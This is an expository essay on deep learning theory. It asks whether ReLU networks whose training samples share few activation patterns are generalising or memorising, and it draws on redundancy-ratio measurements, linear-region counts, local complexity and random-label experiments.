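# Few activation patterns in a neural network: generalisation or memorisation?

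## Activation patterns, hash tables and the question

The activation pattern of a neural network on a given input is the list of which neurons are on and which are off while the network processes that input. Written as a string of 0s and 1s, the list is a binary code for the input. We can run the training samples through a trained network and count how many different codes they produce. If there are far fewer codes than samples, there are two possible explanations. The network may have learned a feature that the samples share, so that many of them switch on the same neurons. Or it may have memorised the samples' labels by storing them under a small set of codes, roughly as a hash table does (a data structure that finds a stored record from a short code computed from its key). Only the first explanation gives a reason to expect the network to do well on new data.

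### Neurons, codes and regions

A neural network is a function with many adjustable parameters. Training changes those parameters until the outputs on a set of labelled samples are close to the labels. The networks here are built from ReLU (rectified linear unit) neurons. Each neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products and adds a constant, the bias. The result is called the pre-activation. If it is positive, the neuron is on and outputs it unchanged. Otherwise, the neuron is off and outputs zero. A layer is a group of neurons that all read the same inputs. In a deep network, each layer after the first reads the outputs of the layer before it.

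A network can be divided into an encoder, the layers that turn an input into a representation, and a readout, the final part that turns the representation into a label. The analyst chooses where to divide the network and which neurons to include in the code. Adding neurons can split one pattern into several but can never merge two, so a count of patterns means little unless the reader knows which neurons it covers.

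An activation region is the set of all inputs that share one activation pattern. Inside a region the whole network is a single affine function, that is, a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. *What training reveals about neural network complexity* (2021) contains a short derivation. Let S(x) be a diagonal matrix with the code of input x along its diagonal, so that multiplying by S(x) keeps the neurons that are on and zeroes the rest. A network with one layer of ReLU neurons is then

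f(x) = v · S(x)(Wx + b) + c,

where W and b hold the neurons' weights and biases, and v and c belong to the readout. The only thing that keeps this formula from being affine is that S changes with x. Hold the code fixed and S becomes a constant matrix, which leaves an affine function. A deeper network has one such matrix per layer, and the same argument goes through, because an affine function of an affine function is affine.

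### A network small enough to do by hand

Münchmeyer and Shiu (2024), in *Shallow Neural Network*, a university lecture, use a network with two inputs and three neurons to show how each region gets its own pattern. The example here has the same size, with numbers chosen for easy arithmetic. The three pre-activations are

z₁ = x₁, z₂ = x₂, z₃ = x₁ + x₂ − 1.

Call the neurons' outputs h₁, h₂ and h₃. The readout computes y = h₁ − 2h₂ + h₃ + 1 and assigns the class "plus" if y is positive and "minus" if y is negative. Six training samples go through it:

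| Sample | Input (x₁, x₂) | Pre-activations | Code | y | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 1) | 2, 1, 2 | 111 | 3 | plus |
| B | (1, 3) | 1, 3, 3 | 111 | −1 | minus |
| C | (3, 2) | 3, 2, 4 | 111 | 4 | plus |
| D | (−1, −2) | −1, −2, −4 | 000 | 1 | plus |
| E | (−2, −1) | −2, −1, −4 | 000 | 1 | plus |
| F | (−1, 1) | −1, 1, −1 | 010 | −1 | minus |

An occupied pattern is one that at least one sample in the dataset produces. Here the six samples occupy three patterns, 111, 000 and 010. *Neural networks behave as hash encoders* (He, Lei and colleagues, 2021) defines the redundancy ratio as (n − m)/n, where n is the number of samples and m is the number of patterns they occupy. The toy network's ratio is (6 − 3)/6 = 0.5. A ratio of 0 means that every sample has its own pattern, and a ratio near 1 means that the samples share very few patterns.

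The formula gives the correct ratio, which is easy to confuse with the proportion of samples that share their code with another sample. He and colleagues describe it as that proportion in their conclusion, but the two numbers differ. In the toy example, the proportion is 0.83, because five of the six samples share their code with another.

### Two kinds of hash table

An ordinary hash table does exact lookup. It applies a hash function to a key to get a bucket number, and stores the record in that bucket. A good hash function scatters its keys, so "Smith" and "Smyth" normally land in unrelated buckets. When two keys land in the same bucket, they collide, and the designer has to work around this. Looking up a key that was never inserted returns nothing, however close it is to a stored key.

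Another kind of hashing is designed to make similar items collide. *Hashing for Similarity Search* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2014) surveys methods for finding the stored items most similar to a query. The central method is locality-sensitive hashing, which draws a hash function at random from a family. Two items within distance R of each other must get the same value with probability at least P₁, and two items more than cR apart must get the same value with probability at most P₂, where c > 1 and P₁ > P₂. Similar inputs therefore tend to get similar codes.

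One of the standard constructions picks a random direction w and records one bit, which is whether the weighted sum w · x is positive. Two inputs at an angle θ get the same bit with probability 1 − θ/π. This bit is the on/off state of a ReLU neuron with random weights and no bias, so the construction closely resembles a layer of neurons.

If two inputs are 18 degrees apart, each bit of their codes agrees with probability 0.9, so in a code of 100 independent bits about 10 will differ. For two inputs at a right angle, about 50 will differ. The number of differing positions, called the Hamming distance, separates the similar pair from the dissimilar pair very well. But even for the similar pair, the chance that all 100 bits agree is 0.9 to the power of 100, or about 1 in 38,000. So a long code can preserve similarity and still give almost every sample its own pattern. Ordinary hash tables are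 designed to give each item a unique code, and a locality-sensitive hash with enough bits produces unique codes too.

Giryes, Sapiro and Bronstein proved a version of this for one whole layer in *Deep Neural Networks with Random Gaussian Weights* (2015). If the layer has m neurons with random Gaussian weights and the inputs are scaled to unit length, then with high probability the scaled Hamming distance between two codes is within an error δ of the angular distance between their inputs, for all pairs at once. Their bound on δ shrinks as m to the power of −1/6, so halving it takes 64 times as many neurons. The theorem cannot be applied repeatedly through the layers of a network, because its output is a string of bits and its input is not. It also does not directly cover weights that training has changed. A trained network is closer to the hash functions described in *A Survey on Learning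 to Hash* (2016), which are fitted to a particular dataset, whereas locality-sensitive hashing ignores the data.

Behaving "like a hash table" could mean exact lookup or nearest-neighbour classification (k-NN) on the activation codes. For the new input (2, −3), the toy network's pre-activations are 2, −3 and −2, so the code is 100, which none of the six samples has. Exact lookup answers only if the new code equals a stored one, so it gives no answer here. k-NN takes the k closest stored samples and returns their majority label. In Hamming distance, 100 is one step from 000 and two steps from both 111 and 010. With k = 2, the neighbours are D and E, so the answer is plus. The network's own output is y = 3, also plus.

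What the comparison implies about generalisation depends on whether the codes work as exact keys or as similarity codes. If they work as exact keys, a network could score perfectly on its training data and do no better than guessing on anything else. If they work as similarity codes, a stored label also applies to inputs with nearby codes, and the table generalises to the extent that nearby codes tend to have the same label. He and colleagues use the word "hash" for both. They test two properties: determinism, which means that almost every training sample has its own code and belongs to exact hashing, and categorisation, which means that codes from the same class lie close together and belongs to similarity hashing. Calling networks "hash encoders" could therefore suggest either kind of hashing.

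### Three meanings of "few"

"Few patterns" needs the same care, because its meaning depends on what we compare the count with. In the toy network, we could compare it with 8, 7 or 3.

A layer of N neurons has 2ᴺ conceivable codes, which is eight for three neurons and about 3 × 10¹⁵⁰ for 500. MNIST, a much-used collection of handwritten digits, has 60,000 training images, so even if every image had its own code, almost none of the 500-neuron layer's conceivable codes would be occupied. The same is true of any real dataset in a layer this size, so the small share of occupied codes isn't evidence of what the network has learned.

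Seven codes occur somewhere in input space. The missing one is 001, which would need x₁ and x₂ both to be negative but their sum to be above 1. Each neuron in a single layer draws a line across the plane (a hyperplane, when there are more inputs), and m lines in general position cut the plane into 1 + m + m(m − 1)/2 pieces, which is 7 for three lines. Hanin and Rolnick (2019) use "few" in this sense in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*. The largest possible number of regions grows exponentially with depth, but they showed that the average number in a randomly initialised network does not depend on depth. It is roughly the number of neurons raised to the number of inputs, divided by the factorial of the number of inputs. For 96 neurons and two inputs, this gives 96²/2 = 4,608 regions, against 2⁹⁶ conceivable codes. The number is still huge when there are many inputs.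 A chart in Münchmeyer and Shiu's lecture shows that 500 neurons and 100 inputs can make more than 10¹⁰⁷ regions, most of them where no data will ever fall.

The six samples occupy three patterns. This count can never exceed the number of samples, and it depends on both the network and the dataset. *Generalization in Nonlinear Least Squares via Learned Feature Geometry* (2026) uses the number of gate patterns occupied by the sample in a bound on generalisation. Designers of similarity search systems make the same distinction between possible and occupied patterns. According to Wang and colleagues, a long code has too many possible buckets to index, so these systems keep only the buckets that contain something.

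From here on, "few patterns" means few occupied patterns relative to the number of samples, or a high redundancy ratio. However, the ratio was close to zero in most of the classifiers that He and colleagues measured.

### Why a low count looks like the opposite of storage

A table that stores every sample separately needs a separate key for each one. If n samples occupy only m patterns, a table keyed by pattern has m entries, and all samples with the same pattern get the same answer. In the toy data, the entry for 000 returns plus and the entry for 010 returns minus. A, B and C share the entry for 111, which is most accurate if it returns their majority label, plus. This table gets five samples right and B wrong. On the face of it, then, few occupied patterns should make rote storage harder.

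The toy network, however, gets all six right, B included. It can do so because the readout receives more than the code. It receives the neurons' actual outputs, and within a region those vary with the input. In the region of 111 the network computes y = 2x₁ − x₂, which is positive at A and C and negative at B. The boundary between plus and minus runs straight through the region. Sharing a pattern commits two inputs to the same affine function and leaves their labels free to differ, so a low count does not by itself rule out memorisation. (The region of 000 is an exception. With every neuron off, the output is the constant 1, and D and E could not have got different labels however one set the readout.)

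The hash-table comparison starts to weaken here, because a hash table uses the code to find a stored record, while a ReLU network uses it to select a function that must then be applied to the input. *Unsupervised Representation Learning via Neural Activation Coding* (2021) treats codes as positions in a space because the distance between two codewords reflects how many linear regions a path between the inputs has to cross. In the toy plane, for example, a path from D to A crosses all three lines.

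### What has to be decided

Held-out data are samples from the same source that were not used in training. A network generalises to the extent that it labels them correctly. The generalisation gap is its accuracy on the training data minus its accuracy on held-out data, so a network with 100% on the training set and 90% on held-out samples has a gap of 10 percentage points. A small gap alone does not show that a network generalises, since one that labels both sets at random has a gap of about zero.

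Interpolation means fitting every training label exactly, including wrong labels. Rote memorisation means fitting a sample's label in a way that helps with no other sample. Writers often use "memorise" for both. For instance, *Memorization capacity of deep ReLU neural networks characterized by width and depth* (2026) is about how small a network can be and still fit N labelled points, which is a question about interpolation because it doesn't consider whether the fit would help with an unseen point. Interpolation also doesn't determine how well a network generalises. Large networks usually have many parameter settings that fit the training data as well as possible, and some of these generalise poorly (Bona-Pellissier, Malgouyres and Bachoc, 2024, *Geometry-induced Implicit Regularization in Deep ReLU Neural Networks*).

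Sample B shows the difference. Suppose the true label is minus everywhere above the line x₂ = 2x₁ in the upper right of the plane. Then fitting B was useful, and a held-out input at (1, 4), which also has the code 111, correctly gets minus. Now suppose that B's label was a clerical error and the whole upper right should be plus. Then fitting B was rote memorisation of a mistake, and it causes the input at (1, 4) to get the wrong label. The weights, codes, redundancy ratio and training accuracy are the same in both cases, which differ only in whether the held-out input is classified correctly.

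A single network can also both generalise and memorise, so we shouldn't expect one answer for the whole network. *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) examines networks trained on modular arithmetic with many wrong labels, and finds both a general rule and memorised errors in the same trained weights.

Suppose a trained ReLU network fits its n training samples, and those samples occupy m activation patterns, with m much smaller than n. Is the low count evidence that the network will label held-out samples correctly, or could the same count arise just as easily if the network had memorised the labels?

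Four views are relevant to the question. On the memorisation view, large networks can fit any labels, so neither a perfect fit nor a tidy set of codes is evidence that the network has learned a rule. A second view is that networks do memorise, but that memorising can itself generalise when what the network stores for one sample also works for similar inputs. The harmless-interpolation view is that a large enough model can fit every label, including the wrong ones, and still predict well on new data. On the representation-learning view, how training arranges the codes matters more than how many there are, especially whether inputs of the same class end up close together.

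## How many activation patterns trained networks use

He and colleagues made the most direct measurements of how many patterns a dataset occupies. They trained image classifiers on two standard ten-class collections, MNIST (60,000 training and 10,000 test images) and CIFAR-10 (50,000 training and 10,000 test photographs of animals and vehicles). Some classifiers were multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), in which every neuron receives all the outputs of the previous layer, and the others were convolutional networks (VGG, ResNet, ResNeXt and DenseNet), which apply the same small sets of weights at every position in an image. For each trained network, they recorded whether each ReLU neuron was on or off for every image and counted the distinct patterns. In the convolutional networks, the redundancy ratio was almost zero on both collections, so nearly every image had its own pattern.

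They then tried to classify the images from the codes alone, using three simple methods. K-Means sorts the codes into ten clusters without using any labels, and the experimenter attaches a label to each cluster afterwards. The second method was k-NN. The third, logistic regression, fits a weighted sum of the bits for each class and picks the class with the highest sum. These are the MNIST results for K-Means and k-NN:

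| Network | k-NN accuracy | K-Means accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 | 99.49% | 99.66% |
| VGG-18 | 99.33% | 99.95% |
| ResNet-18 | 99.32% | 98.96% |
| ResNeXt-26 | 99.24% | 98.31% |
| DenseNet-28 | 98.59% | 69.87% |

The K-Means column is stronger evidence than the k-NN column that training has organised the codes. k-NN on the raw pixels of MNIST is already right about 97% of the time, while K-Means on raw pixels gets well under two-thirds of the digits right. So in four of these five networks, the classes form compact clusters that were not present in the images. In DenseNet-28, the codes have neighbours of the right class, but the classes don't form ten compact clusters.

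### Width, training time and sample size

To see what affects these numbers, He and colleagues varied one factor at a time, mostly in MLPs. On MNIST, they trained 115 networks with one hidden layer (a layer between the input and the output), ranging in width from 3 to 100 neurons. The redundancy ratio fell from nearly 1 in the narrowest networks to almost 0 as the width grew. Accuracy on the codes rose from about 25% to around 70% for K-Means and above 90% for k-NN and logistic regression.

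When there are few neurons, the ratio is high partly because few codes are possible. Three neurons have only eight possible codes, so 60,000 images must give a ratio above 0.999 whatever the network has learned. Ten neurons have 1,024, which still forces the ratio above 0.98. With so few neurons, a low pattern count shows that the code is short, and codes this short are poor at telling digits apart.

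The CIFAR-10 networks had five hidden layers, so even the narrowest, with 10 neurons per layer, had 2⁵⁰ conceivable codes. Their ratio started at only about 0.1 on the training images and 0.04 on the test images, and fell to almost 0 as width increased. The accuracy of k-NN and logistic regression on the codes rose to around 50%, similar to the networks' own accuracy on test images.

Longer training also lowered the ratio and raised the accuracy. But an untrained MLP already had a ratio of almost zero on MNIST, because random weights cut the input space into many small regions and nearly every image lands in its own. This is expected, since a random layer works as a locality-sensitive hash with long codes. A separate code for each image is therefore not evidence of learning, and He and colleagues conclude that determinism alone cannot measure how good a hash code is.

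They report that the untrained codes classify poorly, and explain this by saying that an untrained network may give completely different outputs in neighbouring regions. That explains the network's own bad predictions better than it explains the codes' poor classification, since k-NN on the codes doesn't use the readout. A random layer partly preserves the angles between inputs, so untrained codes should be worse than trained ones but not useless.

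If the ratio is near zero before training and declines steadily from the first checkpoint, taken after one epoch (one pass through the training set), it must have risen sharply during that epoch. So the number of occupied patterns probably drops at the very start of training and then recovers. Other measurements of regions show the same dip.

He and colleagues trained networks on between 10 and 60,000 MNIST images, and between 10 and 40,000 from CIFAR-10, and found that the redundancy ratio fell as the training set grew. It also fell on the test images. This is surprising because, with a fixed set of regions, adding samples should raise the ratio, as new samples increasingly land in regions that others already occupy. Their explanation is that more data makes the network divide the input space more finely, and that this outweighs the crowding. Accuracy on the codes rose with more data, for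 instance from 10% to 45% for k-NN.

They also tested three common ways of restraining training on 345 MLPs: batch normalisation, which rescales each neuron's pre-activations using their average and spread over a batch of samples; weight decay, which penalises large weights; and gradient clipping, which caps the size of each update. All three had smaller effects than width, training time or sample size.

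### Random inputs and single layers

The redundancy ratio did not stay near zero away from the data. It was above 0.8 when He et al. fed MNIST-trained MLPs points drawn uniformly from the unit ball around the origin. They propose that training shrinks the regions where the data lie and leaves distant regions much as they were. To test this, they measured the diameter of each occupied region along a randomly chosen direction. The diameters tended to be smaller for real images than for random points.

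However, the comparison is flawed because the random points were much closer to the origin than any normal image. A typical point in the unit ball in 784 dimensions has length close to 1, while a typical MNIST image has length around 9. The paper describes the two as being on a comparable scale only because every pixel lies between 0 and 1. Near the origin, a neuron's weighted sum is small, so whether it is on depends largely on its bias. Many points would then share the same code even if training had no special effect around the data. Random points with the same lengths as the images would have been a fairer test.

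The results for single layers are more relevant to what a low count means. In MLPs with five hidden layers of 40 neurons, trained on CIFAR-10, the first layer's codes had a ratio of almost 0 and classified rather poorly. In each later layer, the images occupied fewer patterns and the codes classified better. The last layer's code alone classified about as well as the whole network's code. He and colleagues write that the data gradually concentrate into fewer cells from the first layer to the last, and that this helps networks generalise.

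The ratio therefore has no fixed relationship with accuracy. Among MLPs of different widths, those with more occupied patterns had better codes, but within a single MLP, the layers with fewer occupied patterns had better codes.

The link to generalisation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't establish it. The last hidden layer feeds the readout, so training pushes its activation patterns to align with the training labels, whatever those labels are. A network that had memorised shuffled labels might also map its samples to fewer patterns in each successive layer.

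### The missing control

One could check that possibility by training the same network on the same images with fully shuffled labels and comparing the codes, but He and colleagues did not do this. In their closest experiment, they gave random labels to 10%, 20% or 30% of the MNIST training images, and the codes kept both properties in a weaker form. At 30% noise, most of the labels are still right, so the network can learn the digits and memorise the exceptions, and the effects of learning and memorising are hard to separate.

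They also tried random inputs, with every pixel drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, but the training did not converge. After 500 epochs, an MLP with 100 neurons had 11.24% training accuracy, barely better than guessing among ten classes. The network did not memorise its training data, so the experiment doesn't show what the codes of a memorising network look like. That could be tested by training on real images with random labels, which large networks can fit.

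The choice between their two definitions of the redundancy ratio matters only where the ratio is high, as it was for narrow networks and random inputs. The proportion of samples that share a code is at most twice the formula's value, because every shared code has at least two samples. Ten samples in five pairs reach this limit, with a proportion of 1.0 and a formula value of 0.5. When either value is close to zero, the other is too.

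He and colleagues summarise their results in an "activation hash phase chart" with three regimes. In the under-expressive regime, the ratio is well above zero and the codes classify poorly. In the sufficiently-expressive regime, the ratio is almost zero, the codes classify well, and more neurons, time or data make little difference. A critically-expressive regime lies between them, but they have not located its borders. They write that in the under-expressive regime the ratio rises with model size, training time and sample size, which must be a slip, because it falls in their own plots. On this chart, few occupied patterns indicate a network that is too small or has had too little training.

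### A trained network that does use few patterns

*Generalization in Nonlinear Least Squares via Learned Feature Geometry* includes a case that does not fit the chart. The network had one hidden layer of 512 neurons without biases. It was trained with weight decay on a regression task, which means predicting a number instead of a class. The 2,048 inputs lay on a four-dimensional surface inside a 100-dimensional space, and the targets were sums of sine waves at five frequencies.

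After training, the samples occupied orders of magnitude fewer patterns than the network has parameters (51,712). The parameter count is the wrong comparison here, because the samples could have occupied at most 2,048 patterns, which is already 25 times fewer. If "orders of magnitude" means at least a factor of 100, the samples occupied at most about 517 patterns, and the redundancy ratio was roughly 0.75 or higher.

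Training must have produced most of that. By a rough calculation, nearest neighbours in this dataset are about 16 degrees apart, so their codes in an untrained layer of 512 neurons would differ in nearly 50 positions, and almost every sample would start with its own pattern. The network was wide and well trained, but it ended up with few occupied patterns on a smooth target that depends on only four underlying variables. The results of He and colleagues suggest that this usually doesn't happen in image classifiers trained without weight decay.

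### Regions across the input space

All the counts so far are of patterns that samples occupy. Hanin and Rolnick instead counted every region in a part of the input space, whether or not it contained data. Their theorem concerns a network with N neurons and d inputs whose weights and biases are random. When N is at least d, the average number of regions per unit of volume is at most

(T · N)ᵈ / d!,

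where T is a constant that does not depend directly on depth. The theorem covers any cube above a certain size.

The theorem holds under four conditions. The weights must have a continuous distribution, and the biases must have one conditional on the weights. The slope of each neuron's pre-activation with respect to the input must be moderate on average, and the biases must not concentrate too tightly around particular values. These last two conditions determine T. The theorem does not cover networks that reuse weights, such as convolutional networks.

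The reasoning is easiest to follow with a single input variable, where the regions are intervals on a line and each endpoint is a place where some neuron switches on or off. A neuron can create many endpoints only if its pre-activation repeatedly rises and falls, and its bias is set so that these swings cross zero. If the slopes are moderate and the bias is random, each neuron makes only a few crossings per unit of length, so the number of intervals grows in proportion to the number of neurons, N. With d input variables, the same argument applies along each dimension, which suggests that the number of regions grows as N to the power of d.

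With the usual random starting weights, depth doesn't multiply the number of regions on average. It could, because a later layer can cut every piece that an earlier layer made. But the slopes have about the same spread in every layer, so a neuron in the fifth layer crosses zero about as often along a given line as one in the first.

Training could break the conditions on slopes and biases, and Hanin and Rolnick acknowledge that nothing in the theory prevents this. The bound also doesn't restrict the number of codes when a network has fewer neurons than inputs, because it becomes 2ᴺ per unit of volume. MNIST images have 784 inputs, so for the small networks in their experiments the theorem is useful only along lines and flat slices through the input space, which is where they counted codes.

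In ordinary training on MNIST, the number of regions in two-dimensional slices dipped slightly, recovered, and stayed close to its starting value for 20 epochs. Another experiment used a network with three layers of 32 neurons and randomised various fractions of the MNIST labels. The theory predicts about 96 regions, one for each neuron, along a line through the origin and a training image. The counts along these lines stayed near 96 throughout, and they were slightly higher when the network had more wrong labels to memorise.

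For a purer memorisation task, they gave the same architecture random points in the plane with random binary labels. The predicted number of regions was 4,608. Training increased the number of regions, and more memorisation increased it further, but only by a small factor. This pattern held across different learning rates (the size of the training updates) and scales of the starting weights, except on the largest set of points, which the network essentially failed to learn.

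In these experiments, a network that memorises has slightly more regions than one that doesn't, but the difference is too small for the region count to be a good detector of memorisation. The number of occupied patterns could change even if the number of regions didn't, because a network could move its regions so that more or fewer samples share one.

### Exact counts on random labels

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Expressivity Saturation*, extended the random-label experiment to more samples and much longer training. They used the same three layers of 32 neurons and counted every region inside a square that contained all the inputs. Because they left out the rest of the plane, their counts start at about 1,151 instead of 4,608. These are averages over five runs:

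| Random-label samples | Before training | 100 epochs | 10,000 epochs | 50,000 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1,151 | 1,219 | 1,950 | 2,436 |
| 500 | 1,151 | 1,511 | 3,929 | 4,229 |
| 1,000 | 1,153 | 1,288 | 2,774 | 3,152 |
| 2,000 | 1,154 | 1,457 | 1,502 | 1,925 |
| 5,000 | 1,151 | 289 | 452 | 621 |
| 10,000 | 1,152 | 41 | 68 | 41 |

Up to 500 samples, the number of regions grew with the number of labels to memorise, as Hanin and Rolnick had found. Beyond that it fell, and with 10,000 samples the partition almost vanished. Qi and colleagues call this "expressivity saturation" and attribute it to task complexity. However, their pictures of the 10,000-sample networks show no effective boundary between the classes, so failed training is a more natural description. The network had far more random labels than it could fit, and training produced a crude function with few pieces.

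The collapse persists under some changes to training. With 5,000 samples, the region count after 10,000 epochs was 452 in the standard setting, 579 with a different random initialisation and 962 with a different optimiser, all below the starting value. The drop was smaller with three inputs instead of two. The same architecture began with about 12,657 regions, and after 100 epochs it had 12,209 when trained on 10,000 samples and 6,163 when trained on 100,000. Exact counting takes too much computation in higher dimensions, so nobody can repeat this on images.

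The samples can occupy no more patterns than there are regions, so if 10,000 samples fall in 41 regions, their redundancy ratio is at least 0.996. That is far higher than in the image classifiers of He and colleagues, yet the labels here had no rule to learn and the network failed to memorise them. A very high ratio can therefore occur when a network has learned a smooth function, as in the regression experiment, or when it has learned almost nothing.

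### Density close to the data

For images, researchers have measured the density of region boundaries near individual samples. Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk (2024) call this density local complexity in *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why*. To estimate it around an input, they pick random directions at right angles to each other, usually 25, and step a small distance forwards and backwards along each. They pass these points through the network and count the neurons in each layer that are on for some points and off for others. Each such neuron has a boundary running through the neighbourhood.

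In the toy network, stepping 1.2 units along each axis from sample A at (2, 1) changes the state of only the second neuron, because only the line x₂ = 0 is that close. The local complexity is therefore 1. The real experiments used much smaller steps, typically 0.005, because large neighbourhoods become badly distorted as they pass through a deep network, which makes the counts unreliable.

Humayun and colleagues tracked local complexity through long training runs and found three phases. It usually falls at first. It then rises around both training and test samples, generally until the network fits its training set. Much later it falls again. In an MLP with four layers of 200 neurons, trained on 1,000 MNIST images, the second fall began after about 10,000 training steps (weight updates).

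During the second fall, the boundaries move away from the samples and gather near the decision boundary, where the network switches from one class to another. Humayun and colleagues call this region migration. Local complexity had also fallen around random points, so those measurements did not show where the boundaries had gone. To check, they computed the exact regions on a flat slice through three training images and found the boundaries crowded along the decision boundary.

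They were interested in grokking, a network's sudden improvement on new data long after it has fitted its training data. In many of their runs, ordinary test accuracy had levelled off long before the migration, but accuracy improved late on adversarial examples, which are test images with small changes chosen to fool the network. They call this delayed robustness. In the runs where test accuracy itself improved late, it also did so after the second fall had begun.

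The title overstates how general this is. Adding batch normalisation prevented the late gain in robustness or delayed it considerably. In a ResNet-18 trained with batch normalisation on the full ImageNet dataset, local complexity kept rising with no sign of migration. Humayun and colleagues explain that batch normalisation pulls the boundaries towards the training data. They have no theory of why the migration, when it does occur, happens so late.

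They also trained networks on randomly labelled MNIST images, which is the closest experiment here to the control missing from He and colleagues' work. With more random labels, the rise lasted longer and the migration came later. With real labels, the migration came earlier when there was more data. So the timing depends on how much a network has to memorise. But the migration also happened in the networks trained on random labels, so sparse boundaries around the training samples late in training do not show that a network has learned a rule.

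Patel and Montúfar (2024), in *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks*, gave the idea a formal definition. They add a little random noise to every bias and ask how densely, on average, the region boundaries then pass through a point x. Averaging over the data gives the local complexity, which they show is approximately

Σᵢ E[ ‖∇zᵢ(x)‖ · ρᵢ(zᵢ(x)) · 1ᵢ(x) ].

The sum runs over all neurons. zᵢ is neuron i's pre-activation without its bias, and ‖∇zᵢ(x)‖ measures how steeply it changes with the input at x. ρᵢ is the probability density of the noisy bias at the value that makes the neuron switch at x, and 1ᵢ(x) is 1 if the neuron can affect the output there and 0 otherwise. A sample has high local complexity when many neurons are close to switching there and have pre-activations that change steeply.

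Patel and Montúfar reproduced the late fall and the gain in robustness on 1,000 MNIST images. They also proved inequalities that tie low local complexity to representations that vary in few directions and, under further conditions, to outputs that change slowly around the data. The second link may explain the robustness, because attacks that follow the slope of the output have little slope to follow when it is nearly flat. They warn that the quantities can move in more complicated ways during training than the inequalities suggest. They leave bounding the generalisation gap in terms of local complexity to future work.

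*Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026) illustrated the same migration on MNIST in an MLP with residual connections, which add an earlier layer's output to a later one.

### Do regions near the data shrink or grow?

Humayun and colleagues found that regions around the data get larger late in training, whereas He and colleagues propose that these regions get smaller as training goes on. Both can be at least partly right about what they measured.

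Region migration barely affects the redundancy ratio. Two MNIST images are typically about 10 units apart, over a thousand times the step of 0.005 that Humayun and colleagues used. Boundaries can move away from each image and still run between the images, so every image keeps its own code while its region grows. The redundancy ratio can therefore stay at zero even if local complexity falls late in training.

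The region diameters are harder to reconcile, since they do measure size. He and colleagues compared networks after 10 and 500 epochs. Whether they stopped before the second fall depends on whether training is counted in epochs or steps. For Humayun and colleagues, 10,000 steps on 1,000 images came to 2,000 epochs, later than 500. But He and colleagues' 500 epochs on the full MNIST training set, at about 469 steps each, came to roughly 234,000 steps, well past 10,000. The networks also differed. He and colleagues measured the diameters in MLPs with a single layer of 50 to 70 neurons, and Humayun and colleagues found that narrower and shallower networks migrate later.

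There is less disagreement about early training. Hanin and Rolnick saw a slight dip and recovery over 20 epochs on MNIST, about 9,400 steps, which matches the first fall and the start of the rise in local complexity. The jump in He and colleagues' redundancy ratio during the first epoch would also fit. For late training, the best-supported answer is that regions around the data grow again in networks several layers deep without batch normalisation, if training continues long after the network fits its data. In He and colleagues' small networks, these regions may have kept shrinking.

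*Regime Change Hypothesis* (2026) notes that comparatively few works follow activation patterns directly through training, and treats when they stabilise as an open question. Tracking both the redundancy ratio and the local complexity in one long run could settle the disagreement over region size. Repeating the run with shuffled labels would supply the missing control.

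## The case for memorisation: networks fit random labels

To test whether a perfect fit to the training set is evidence that a network has learned a rule, we can train the same network in the same way on random labels. If it fits these badly, its success on the real labels suggests that it learned a rule from them. If it fits the random labels just as well, its training accuracy is not evidence that it learned a rule, because it would have fit the training set perfectly either way.

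Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, found that image classifiers could fit random labels. Bansal, Kaplun and Barak (2020), in *Understanding generalization requires rethinking deep learning?*, wrote that, as a result, we could learn "nothing at all" about performance on unseen data from training performance. On the memorisation view, a network and training procedure that can store 50,000 arbitrary labels may store the real ones in the same way, and any order in the activation patterns may be a by-product of that storage.

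### The randomisation test

Zhang and colleagues trained on six versions of CIFAR-10:

- True labels: the original images and labels.
- Partially corrupted labels: each image has a probability p of getting a class drawn at random in place of its label.
- Random labels: every image gets a class drawn at random.
- Shuffled pixels: one fixed rearrangement of the pixels, the same for all training and test images.
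- Random pixels: a different rearrangement for each image.
- Gaussian: random noise with the same mean and variance as the real images.

The random labels stayed the same from one epoch to the next, so the networks had a fixed set of labels to memorise. The networks were a small version of Inception (a convolutional network that applies filters of several sizes side by side), AlexNet (an older convolutional network) and two MLPs. The training settings were the same for true and random labels. Without regularisation (measures that restrain a network from fitting noise), every network reached 100% training accuracy on the true labels.

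| Network | Parameters | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception | 1,649,402 | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| Inception without batch normalisation | 1,649,402 | 82.00% | 100% | 10.12% |
| AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| MLP, 3 layers of 512 | 1,735,178 | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |
| MLP, 1 layer of 512 | 1,209,866 | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

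Networks that fit their training data perfectly or nearly perfectly therefore had test accuracies from 10%, which is chance level, to 86%. Even among networks trained on true labels, test accuracy varied by 35 percentage points.

Networks of this size can easily store the labels. Fifty thousand labels from ten classes amount to about 166,000 bits, or one bit for every ten parameters in Inception. With random labels, the loss was slow to start falling but then fell quickly, and total training time grew only by a small constant factor. Networks also fitted the random pixels and the Gaussian noise, and began to do so sooner than with random labels on real photographs. Zhang and colleagues suggest that noise images lie further apart than photographs of the same kind of object, which makes it easier to give them arbitrary labels. An MLP with 100 neurons failed to fit random inputs in experiments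 by He and colleagues, so size probably matters.

Zhang and colleagues also ran the test on ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes. Inception V3, a larger network, fitted 95.20% of the random labels, even though they had not adjusted any settings for the purpose. Its test accuracy was 0.11%, close to the 0.1% expected from guessing.

The networks fitted the CIFAR-10 training set perfectly at every level of label corruption. Test error rose steadily with corruption until it reached 90%, the error rate of random guessing. At intermediate levels, the same network learned the signal left in the labels and fitted the wrong labels by brute force.

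### Regularisation does not explain the difference

Regularisation, which is meant to stop networks from memorising, improves test accuracy, but large networks can generalise without it. Zhang and colleagues tested three kinds: weight decay, dropout (which switches off randomly chosen neurons during training) and data augmentation (which trains on altered copies of the images, such as random crops). On CIFAR-10, Inception's test accuracy was 89.05% with random crops and weight decay, and 85.75% with neither. The effect on ImageNet was larger. Accuracy there was 77.84% with all three kinds, 72.95% with augmentation alone and 59.80% with no regularisation, which is still about 600 times the accuracy of guessing.

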